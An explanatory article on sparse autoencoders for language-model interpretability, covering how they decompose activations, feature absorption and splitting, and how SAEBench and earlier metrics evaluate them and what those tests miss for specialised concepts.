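# Benchmarks for Sparse Autoencoder Features and What They Miss in Specialised Domains

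## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why is it hard to evaluate?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. Ideally each part stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge, or an error in a line of code. Since 2023, SAEs have become one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network computes its output. Researchers have needed to tell good SAEs from bad ones, but this has turned out to be harder than building them.

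### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for each token is a list of numbers, often thousands, called activations. This list is a vector, so it can also be treated as a point or a direction in a space with one dimension per number. A neuron is roughly a single position in the list.

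Most neurons do not stand for a single thing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition. As Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. A 1,000-dimensional space has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for far more at nearly right angles, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still describes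 it as one. It also may not fully explain polysemantic neurons, since Bricken and colleagues show with a one-neuron example that a model can lower its prediction error by letting a neuron respond to two features even where superposition is impossible.

Reading neurons one by one can therefore miss things that the model handles. In Bricken and colleagues' model, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, and the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The SAE had a unit for Arabic script, which accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the unit fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic. For 82% of the SAE units sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with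 the unit.

### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list f of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. Each entry of f is the activation strength of one *latent*. Each latent has a column in the decoder matrix, called its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results. The set of directions is the SAE's dictionary, and the number of latents is the *width*.

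In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out before testing many variants of it, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second is the sum of all latent strengths, and λ sets how much error the SAE will accept in return for a sparser description.

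Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers, and an SAE of width five with no decoder offset. Let latent 2 have the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and latent 5 the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The model produces the activation x = (1.9, 3.6, 1.5). The encoder returns f = (0, 3, 0, 0, 2), so the reconstruction is

3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 3.6, 1.6).

The squared error is 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. With λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.01 × (3 + 2) = 0.05, for a total loss of 0.07. The middle number, 3.6, illustrates the trouble with neurons, because it adds 2.4 from one latent to 1.2 from the other and you can't separate the two by looking at that position alone. The two directions also overlap, so measuring how far x points along each would give 4.02 and 3.36 instead of 3 and 2. The encoder's learned weights and offsets have to correct for the difference.

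Two latents were active in this example. The average number of latents active on one token, over a large sample of text, is the SAE's *L0*. Ideally, training would minimise L0 directly, but ordinary gradient training can't do this because a count changes in jumps. The basic design therefore penalises the sum of the activations instead. TopK SAEs avoid the problem by keeping only the K strongest latents. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) give each latent a learned threshold below which it is set to zero, and penalise the count itself using an approximate gradient.

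Real SAEs are much bigger. The three that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on the average token. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. A large SAE may also leave many of its latents unused. In the largest of the three, 65% of the latents did not fire once over a sample of 10 million tokens. Most of these are presumably useless, though a latent for something very rare would look the same in a sample of that size.

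### Latents, features and concepts

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for whatever the model itself represents. Lieberum and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by calling the units latents. The distinction matters because most of the difficulty of evaluation comes from mismatches between the two. A *latent* is a unit of a trained SAE, and researchers can list every latent and observe when it activates. A *feature* is a property that the model represents, which a latent may capture fully, partly or not at all. A *concept* is a property that people have defined and labelled, such as "this passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", and most tests of SAEs measure latents against concepts.

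The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent, 34M/31164353 in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE. When it fires strongly, the text almost always refers to the bridge, but when it fires weakly, the text may be about other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues consider three explanations without choosing between them: the model's own feature may be broader than the concept, the SAE may have separated two features badly, or the human description may be slightly off. When they forced the latent to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the latent is connected to something the model uses.

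The converse, whether the latent fires every time the bridge comes up, is harder to test. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives two reasons: it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way, and many latents may represent something narrower than their descriptions, so they are right not to fire on some text that seems to fit. The paper offers only a basic check, which the latent passed, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. This is probably enough for a bridge, but it would not be enough for a diagnosis, where the missed cases are the ones that matter.

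Researchers usually connect concepts to activations with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on texts that people have labelled as having or lacking a concept. The probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations. An SAE needs no labels, so it may find things that nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do. Several of the standard tests train a probe on a few of the SAE's latents instead of the raw activations, to see whether those few are enough to identify the concept.

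### The missing answer key

SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a complete list of the language model's "true features" to check them against, the way one can check an image classifier against a list of correct answers. Researchers therefore can't directly measure how well an SAE has learned those features, and they rely on proxies instead (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*).

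The difficulty of evaluating SAE features was clear from the start. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work and tried a measure of total information, but it favoured some SAEs with hundreds of latents active per token over sparser ones, and it did not generally track how readable the latents were. They instead used several signals, including reading latents by eye and testing the method on toy models whose features they had put in themselves. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable metric for the quality of an SAE or its latents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues repeated the statement in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

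A complete list of features may not even exist. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they have some evidence for the former. They trained two copies of their model from different random starting points and an SAE on each, and the typical latent in one SAE had a close match in the other (a median correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons). But the two copies shared an architecture and a training set, so the result is stronger evidence that the method is repeatable than that there is a fixed set of features.

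Without a known set of correct features to compare against, most work on SAEs has aimed for low reconstruction error at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary SAE of infinite width and an L0 of 1. It could keep a separate latent for every activation vector the model produces, so the word "bank" would have a different latent in each sentence. Reconstruction would be perfect and the description as sparse as possible, but the dictionary would be a lookup table from which a reader would learn nothing about what any two states have in common. No actual SAE comes close to this, but optimising for reconstruction and sparsity favours changes in that direction.

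### Hierarchy and feature splitting

A milder form of the problem arises because some concepts are subsets of others. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary that followed this hierarchy would have a latent for mammals and a latent for pigs, and both would fire on the word "pig". If the SAE instead builds the mammal direction into the pig latent, the mammal latent doesn't need to fire on pigs, and the SAE gets the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. The supposed mammal latent then covers mammals except pigs, a fault known as feature absorption.

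Widening an SAE has a related effect, *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents divide up what one latent covered in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues observed this with base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64. The SAE with 4,096 had three, of which one fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text. The SAE with 16,384 had many more. On a test that measures how well a single latent covers all base64 text, the smallest dictionary would do best, even though the larger ones capture finer distinctions that the model seems to make.

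Whether splitting is good or bad depends on what the dictionary is for. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary may serve as a summary of a large one. Lieberum and colleagues raise the concern that the sparsity penalty may lead wide SAEs to use their extra latents for frequent combinations of features they already have. If so, a much wider SAE could still lack a latent for a rare medical term.

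### The public dictionaries

Much of the evaluation work uses SAEs that Google DeepMind has released for its open Gemma models. Gemma Scope, released in 2024, contains more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2. Each has between about 16,000 and about 1 million latents, for a total of over 30 million, though many probably overlap. Training them took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, which is why so many outside researchers use them instead of training their own. Google DeepMind trained them on text with the same distribution as the general text used to train the first Gemma models. When Lieberum and colleagues compared different kinds of text, the SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, and they suspect this is because the training data was mostly English.

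Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* followed in December 2025, covering the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs for every layer and versions adapted to the chat models. Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, to help the SAEs find more useful concepts. The team has since made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, so these dictionaries may remain the common reference for some time.

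### Three ways a specialised feature can be missing

Suppose a cardiologist searches one of these dictionaries for a latent that tracks a particular heart rhythm disorder, and no evaluation reports one. The model may not represent the disorder. A small model might not distinguish its name from other rare medical words, in which case no SAE could recover the feature. A linear probe on the raw activations gives a partial check. If the probe fails at every layer, the feature is probably absent, though the probe could also fail because there are too few labelled examples or because the feature is not a single direction. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

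Alternatively, the model may represent the disorder, but the SAE did not learn it. Chanin's audit includes an artificial case where the missing features can be counted, using a synthetic model with 16,384 known features and SAEs with only 4,096 latents. Assuming each SAE learns roughly the most frequent features, it misses 12,288. In a real language model, the total number of features is unknown, and McDougall and colleagues still list measuring what SAEs miss as an open problem. A wider SAE, or one trained on cardiology text, might help.

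The last possibility is that the latent exists but no test covers it. Chanin counts 5 datasets in SAEBench's original sparse-probing test, 113 in a later variant, and 2 in each of two other tests. If none of them contains labelled examples of the disorder, a latent that tracks it perfectly gets no direct credit. By looking through examples, Bricken and colleagues found their latent for base64 that decodes to readable text, and probably no one would have written a test for it beforehand. In this case, the cardiologist needs a set of texts labelled by someone who knows the disorder, and training a new SAE would be wasted effort.

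## What do the standard benchmarks measure?

Before 2024, researchers mostly compared SAE designs by training each one at several levels of sparsity, plotting reconstruction error against L0, and preferring the design with the lower curve. This plot is easy to make and needs no labels, but a dictionary that works as a lookup table would look perfect on it. Researchers therefore began to add tests of how useful the latents are. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) calls SAEBench, a collection of such tests, the standard benchmark for SAEs.

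### Four tests from OpenAI

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) presented an earlier collection of metrics in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents, and scored them in four ways.

Downstream loss measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's own activations. Probe loss uses 61 labelled yes-or-no datasets on topics such as sentiment, language, occupations and common phrases like "blood pressure". For each dataset, Gao and colleagues fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and recorded the best result, so a good score means that at least one latent follows the concept closely. To measure ablation sparsity, they set one latent to zero and estimated the share of the model's output scores that changed over the following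 tokens. The share was 10–14% for SAE latents and 60% for single positions in the activation vector, which fits the hypothesis that natural features have narrow effects.

Gao and colleagues' explainability test dealt with an error in earlier work, where a language model's description of a unit could be far too broad and still score well. For example, the description "all instances of 'stop'" received a high score for a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description has good recall, because it covers nearly every case in which the unit fires, but poor precision, because it also covers many cases in which the unit doesn't fire. Checking precision with GPT-4 cost too much, so they described latents with short token patterns instead. A program can check these patterns with little compute, but they only capture very simple latents.

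Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four tests. A higher L0 made latents harder to describe with token patterns but improved probe loss and ablation sparsity, up to a point. Gao and colleagues called the probe test "quite noisy" and wrote that it "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". The second criticism applies to any test that starts with a list of concepts.

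### The design of SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a suite that a single script could run in one to two hours per SAE. This favours short texts, existing datasets and classifiers that need little compute over anything that takes an expert's time. They chose eight tests and trained more than 200 SAEs to try them on, covering seven designs and widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens, in the same order, from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each SAE decomposes a middle layer of either Gemma 2 2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M. Since so much is held constant, a difference in score between two of these SAEs probably comes from their design, width or L0.

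Two of the tests, loss recovered and automated interpretability, need no labelled concepts. The other six start with something people chose: a profession, a language, a city's country, a body of biology text or, for the absorption metric, the first letter of a word.

### Loss recovered

This test is a rescaled version of downstream loss. Let H_orig be the language model's average loss when it predicts the next token, H* its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer, and H_0 its loss when zeros replace them. Then

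$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE in place is 3.2, and the loss with the activation replaced by zeros is 10. The score is (3.2 − 10) / (3.0 − 10) = 6.8 / 7, or about 0.97. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the SAE as without it, and a score of 0 means the SAE is no better than zeroing the activation. SAEBench computes the losses on 3,200 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

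The score makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing a layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. In the example, an SAE that raised the loss to 3.7 would still score 0.90. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Small differences near the top of the scale therefore matter a great deal, and a score of 0.97 does not show that the SAE has kept 97% of the model's knowledge.

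### Automated interpretability

The older way to score a description of a latent is simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. A language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the latent fires at each token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed an easier task, detection, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, a language model reads a whole passage and decides only whether the latent fires anywhere in it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost for 1.5 million latents at about $1,300 with this approach, against about $200,000 with earlier methods.

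SAEBench uses a form of detection. It samples 1,000 latents at random from those that fire at all, and records their activations on 2 million tokens of the Pile. GPT-4o-mini writes a description of each latent from passages in which it fired, with the tokens it fired on marked. The judge then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages in shuffled order. Two are passages where the latent fires most strongly, two are sampled with weighting by activation strength, and ten are random. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score reflects how often it is right.

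A high detection score means that a short description is enough to pick out the kind of passage in which the latent fires, even if the description is not exact. Paulo and colleagues call detection more forgiving than simulation because the judge need not find the token that activates the latent. In their stricter variant, fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are correct. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that detection and fuzzing scores together have a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so these two tests, which need less compute than simulation, measure something related but clearly different.

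The score also depends on the mix of passages. A latent that is inactive on most text will be inactive on nearly all of the ten random passages. If the score is the plain share of correct predictions, a judge that always answered "no" would get about 10 out of 14, or 0.71, so only scores above that are informative. Random passages are also unlikely to be near misses. The description "all instances of 'stop'" would pass for the "don't stop" unit unless one of the ten happened to contain the word "stop", so the precision problem that Gao and colleagues raised largely remains. The judge's instructions can favour everyday language too. The detection prompt printed in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, casts the model as a linguistics researcher and uses "male pronouns" and "text with negative sentiment" as sample features.

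In a control experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of the same network with random weights. The SAEs from the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability. This may be because a random network still passes on information about which token it is processing, and a latent that fires on one particular word is easy to describe. Whatever the cause, the score measures whether latents are easy to describe, and they can be even in a network that has learned nothing.

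### k-sparse probing

This test measures whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept. It derives from probe loss, but SAEBench chooses the latents more simply. It averages each latent's activation over all the tokens in a passage, then compares these averages between passages that have the concept and passages that lack it. It takes the k latents with the largest difference and trains a linear probe on those alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on new passages. Karvonen and colleagues run the test with k set to 1, 2 and 5 but focus on k = 1, because a person reading the dictionary would like one latent per concept.

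There are 35 yes-or-no tasks, which come from five datasets:

| Dataset | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Bias in Bios (online biographies) | The person's profession |
| Amazon reviews | The product category, and whether the review is positive |
| Europarl (European Parliament proceedings) | The language |
| GitHub | The programming language |
| AG News | The topic of the article |

Each task has 4,000 training passages and 1,000 test passages, all cut to 128 tokens.

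Nearly all of these are properties of a whole text, so averaging over tokens suits them. In a 128-token French passage, a latent that fires at strength 2 on every token averages 2, while one that fires at strength 20 on a single token averages about 0.16, even if that token is the only one that matters. Karvonen and colleagues also tried the maximum over the passage and kept the average because it gave slightly higher accuracy, but they compared the two on the same sort of whole-text task.

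On the trained Gemma model, every SAE clearly beat the 0.65 scored by a probe on a single position of the raw activation vector. The test also separated the trained Pythia-1B from its random copy much better than automated interpretability did. However, it is a weak tool for choosing between SAEs because their scores fall within a narrow range regardless of design, width or L0. Gao and colleagues had much the same problem with 61 datasets.

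### RAVEL

Probing shows that a latent correlates with a concept, but the language model might not use that latent. RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024 to evaluate interpretability methods in general, tests this by intervention. It measures whether changing some latents alters one fact about an entity without altering the others.

In the standard RAVEL example, the goal is to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The language model processes a prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo, and the SAE encodes the activation at the last token of each city's name. The test copies the values of certain latents from the Tokyo encoding into the Paris encoding, decodes the result, and puts it back into the model. If the model now completes "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", the intervention succeeds on the cause metric. If the model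 still completes "People in Paris speak the language" with "French", the intervention succeeds on the isolation metric. The RAVEL score is the average of the two metrics.

SAEBench chooses which latents to copy by training a mask that switches each latent on or off. It trains the mask on 7,000 examples and scores the result on 3,000 others. The data cover cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). SAEBench keeps the 500 names and 90 sentence templates on which the model is most accurate, so a failure should come from the SAE rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. For comparison, a supervised method that learns its own directions from the labels scores 0.87.

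A high score means that the SAE lets a researcher edit one attribute separately from others. It does not show that the attribute is represented by only a few latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few key latents can alter the model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. The pairing of country and continent also seems badly chosen. If an edit changes Paris's country to Japan, its continent should change to Asia too, but the isolation metric counts that second change as a side effect.

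### Spurious correlation removal

The next two tests set latents to zero instead of changing them to other values. This is a harder test of whether an SAE has isolated a concept, because removing the concept completely requires finding every latent that carries it.

To measure spurious correlation removal (SCR), SAEBench uses the biographies of professors and nurses to build a training set in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It trains a linear probe on this set to tell the two professions apart. Because gender and profession coincide perfectly, the probe learns both. SAEBench then removes the latents for gender and measures how well the same probe recognises professions on a balanced set, which includes female professors and male nurses.

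To find the latents for gender, SAEBench trains a second probe on gender alone. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, where both zeroing tests first appeared, rank each latent a by

$$I(a) = (d_a \cdot p)\,(\bar{a}_{pos} - \bar{a}_{neg})$$

Here d_a is the latent's decoder direction, p is the probe's weight vector, and the last bracket is the difference between the latent's average activation on texts with the concept and on texts without it. A latent ranks high if its direction lines up with the probe's and it fires more for one gender than for the other. For its main results, SAEBench zeroes the 20 highest-ranked latents, few enough for a person to inspect by hand.

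The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

Suppose the biased probe gets 65% of professions right on the balanced set (A_base), a probe trained on fair data gets 95% (A_oracle), and the biased probe gets 80% after the gender latents are zeroed (A_abl). The score is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, meaning that zeroing those latents recovered half of the accuracy lost to the bias. If it had also removed information about professions, A_abl would have risen less, or even fallen. SAEBench runs this test on four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon categories, such as books against CDs and vinyl, where the false cue is whether the review is positive.

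Marks and colleagues built the original task on a method in which a person reads the latents and decides which are irrelevant to the profession. In their earlier paper, Karvonen and colleagues replaced that person with a language model, which agreed moderately with their own labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81, and SAEBench leaves the filter out. This makes the test fast, but nobody reads the latents when it runs. The score therefore measures how well the SAE separates two concepts, and only indirectly whether a person could have found the right latents.

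### Targeted probe perturbation

Few datasets contain a usable false cue, but targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only a dataset that sorts texts into classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon categories. TPP trains one probe per class, finds the latents that contribute most to each probe, zeroes the set for one class at a time, and measures every probe's accuracy again. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the other classes.

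Suppose zeroing the latents for dentists lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.70, while the other four probes lose 0.03 on average. The result for dentists is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22. A high score means that different classes depend on different latents. A low score can mean either that zeroing the latents barely affects the dentist probe or that it lowers the accuracy of all five probes by similar amounts.

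SCR and TPP rank SAEs differently, although the two metrics seem similar. SCR scores tend to peak at an L0 between 20 and 200, while TPP scores keep rising beyond an L0 of 400. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse SAEs pack several concepts into each active latent, which would lower TPP scores, but this does not explain why SCR scores are not lowered in the same way.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is the only test in the suite with specialised content. It uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and a body of biology text. SAEBench selects latents that fire often on the biology text and rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. It then measures how far the model's accuracy falls on the biology questions, accepting only settings that keep accuracy above 99% on unrelated subjects such as geography and American history. Questions count only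 if the unaltered model answers them reliably.

A high unlearning score means that a small group of latents separates this area of biology from everything else. A biologist would want much finer distinctions, but latents that respond to biological writing in general could score as well as latents for particular organisms or processes. The test is also fragile. Gemma 2 2B could answer enough questions to be tested on only one of the existing question sets for unlearning, and the Gemma Scope SAEs from the deepest layers tested scored near zero at every width. When Ghosh and colleagues ran the whole suite on their own SAEs, unlearning results depended more on the exact configuration than the results of any other test.

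### What the scores showed

At a width of 65,000 and the L0 values that most researchers use, the nested Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, k-sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Their margins on absorption and SCR were 30–40%. Their reconstruction was slightly worse than that of TopK SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs, a variant that lets the number of active latents differ between tokens. Anyone relying on the old graph would therefore have passed over the design that did best on most of the other measures.

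The count of five is slightly too favourable to Matryoshka SAEs. On the project's web page, Karvonen and colleagues describe them as only "near best" on sparse probing, where the ReLU SAE, the oldest design, scored highest at an L0 above 200. Their lead on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model, which probably represents professions and demographics less well. If so, tests like SCR can compare SAEs only where the language model represents the concept well.

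Width and L0 pull the tests in different directions:

| Test | Effect of a wider dictionary | Effect of a higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Often worse |
| k-sparse probing | Little difference | Best at moderate values for most designs |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs | Better |
| SCR | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka SAEs | Best at moderate values |
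| TPP | Worse in the Gemma Scope SAEs | Better |

Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million latents, and they suspect feature splitting is the cause. If a wide SAE divides "nurse" among dozens of narrow latents, zeroing 20 of them leaves much of the concept intact. The pattern could also arise simply because 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary, so they varied the number from 5 to 500. Most designs without nesting still did worse at the greater width. As with base64, though, the narrow latents may track real distinctions, which SCR does not reward.

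No single L0 was best for everything, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also advise researchers to test new designs across a range of L0 values, because a design can appear to improve a score only because it was tested at a more favourable L0. Training details can also distort comparisons. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to show less absorption than newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, ReLU SAEs showed the most, and the earlier result was probably a side effect of the many latents that never fired.

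Most scores approached their final level after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on fewer tokens scored close to the 500-million-token version on loss recovered, sparse probing and TPP, and sometimes beat it on several other tests. Ghosh and colleagues then paired the latents of each of these SAEs one to one with those of the 500-million-token version. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million.

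Two SAEs can get similar scores with largely different latents. Some mismatch would remain at any budget, since earlier work found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random initialisations also learn substantially different latents. A benchmark score may therefore justify a claim about an SAE as a whole, such as that it reconstructs well, but it gives little assurance that a particular latent would reappear in a second training run.

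### The limits its authors state

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their concept-based tests cover only concepts with reliable labels, which are a small subset of what a language model represents. With 35 tasks and k = 1, k-sparse probing can score at most 35 of 65,000 latents. Automated interpretability tests 1,000 latents, but only for whether each has a workable description, and nobody specifies in advance what the dictionary should contain. The small number of concepts also makes some scores noisy, a problem Chanin examines in detail in a 2026 audit.

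Karvonen and colleagues list other limits. The suite covers two language models and mostly one layer of each. It does not measure the insight researchers gain by examining individual latents. On several tasks, simpler methods without an SAE do better, but the suite keeps these tasks for variety. Some scores are also meaningful only in the comparison for which they were designed. On TPP, for example, SAEs from the random copy of Pythia-1B score higher than those from the trained model, probably because probes on a random network are much less accurate to begin with. For these reasons, they decline to combine the eight results into one number, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

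The concept-based tests (sparse probing, SCR and TPP) can run on any texts with suitable labels, not just labels for professions and product categories. Karvonen and colleagues invite others to contribute new tests, and name sparse probing on biology models as one possible extension.

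## How do absorption and token-level tests work?

The eighth test in SAEBench measures feature absorption, in which, for example, a latent for mammals stops firing on pigs because a latent for pigs has taken over its role there. Unlike k-sparse probing and the two zeroing tests, it scores latents at single tokens instead of averaging over a passage. Although the test uses spelling, this makes it relevant to specialised fields, where someone who reads a latent as "heart rhythm disorders" needs to know whether it fires on the specific disorder they care about.

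### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

The word "short" implies "starts with S", just as "pig" implies "mammal", so absorption lets an SAE fire one latent on "short" instead of two. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), which named the problem, proves for a simple case that this lowers the training loss.

Let f₁ be the direction of the parent feature ("starts with S") and f₂ the direction of the child ("short"), both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The child never appears without the parent, so an activation is f₁, f₁ + f₂ or zero. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much absorption there is:

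| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 (parent) | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Latent 2 (child) | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

On f₁ alone, latent 1 fires at strength 1 and latent 2 stays at zero. On f₁ + f₂, latent 1 fires at 1 − δ and latent 2 at 1, which gives the reconstruction

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The δ cancels, so the reconstruction is perfect at any level of absorption. But the sum of the latent strengths, which the basic SAE design penalises, does depend on δ. If p₁₀ is the probability of the parent alone and p₁₁ the probability of both, the expected sum is

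$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta)$$

In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained, the parent is present in 25% of activations and the child in 5%, so p₁₀ is 0.20 and p₁₁ is 0.05. Two honest latents cost 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and full absorption costs 0.25. Training therefore pushes δ towards 1, where latent 1 is off whenever the child is present. (The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which many SAEs forbid. With the length fixed, the child latent would have to fire at about 1.41, which is still less than the 2 that the honest pair costs.)

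The toy SAE had four latents for four features, so a shortage of latents can't explain the absorption. When all four features fired independently, the SAE recovered each of them. When the second feature could fire only together with the first, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its latent still fired alongside the child, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it switched off once the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. So absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy, only a strong tendency for one feature to occur with another. BatchTopK SAEs don't penalise the sum of strengths, but they absorb too, because using one fewer latent on one token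 lets them use another elsewhere to reduce the error.

### The first-letter task

To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a hierarchy in which they knew the right answer for every case. They used spelling, because a program can label every token in the vocabulary with its first letter. A model receives a common word such as "short" as a single token rather than as separate letters, so it has to learn from its training text that the word starts with S.

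Most of the experiments use Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The prompt gives a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues read the activations at the token "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. For each letter, they then chose the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. Usually one or two latents stood out clearly.

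They scored these latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that fall on tokens with the right letter, and recall is the share of tokens with that letter on which it fires. A latent with perfect precision that misses half of those tokens has an F1 of 0.67.

No SAE matched the probes. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in sparse SAEs, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. The best average F1 came at an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. But the best L0 differed between letters, and rare ones like Z did best at the lowest L0, so these ranges are a poor guide to the right L0 for any particular concept.

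### The case of "short"

In a layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants, fires instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

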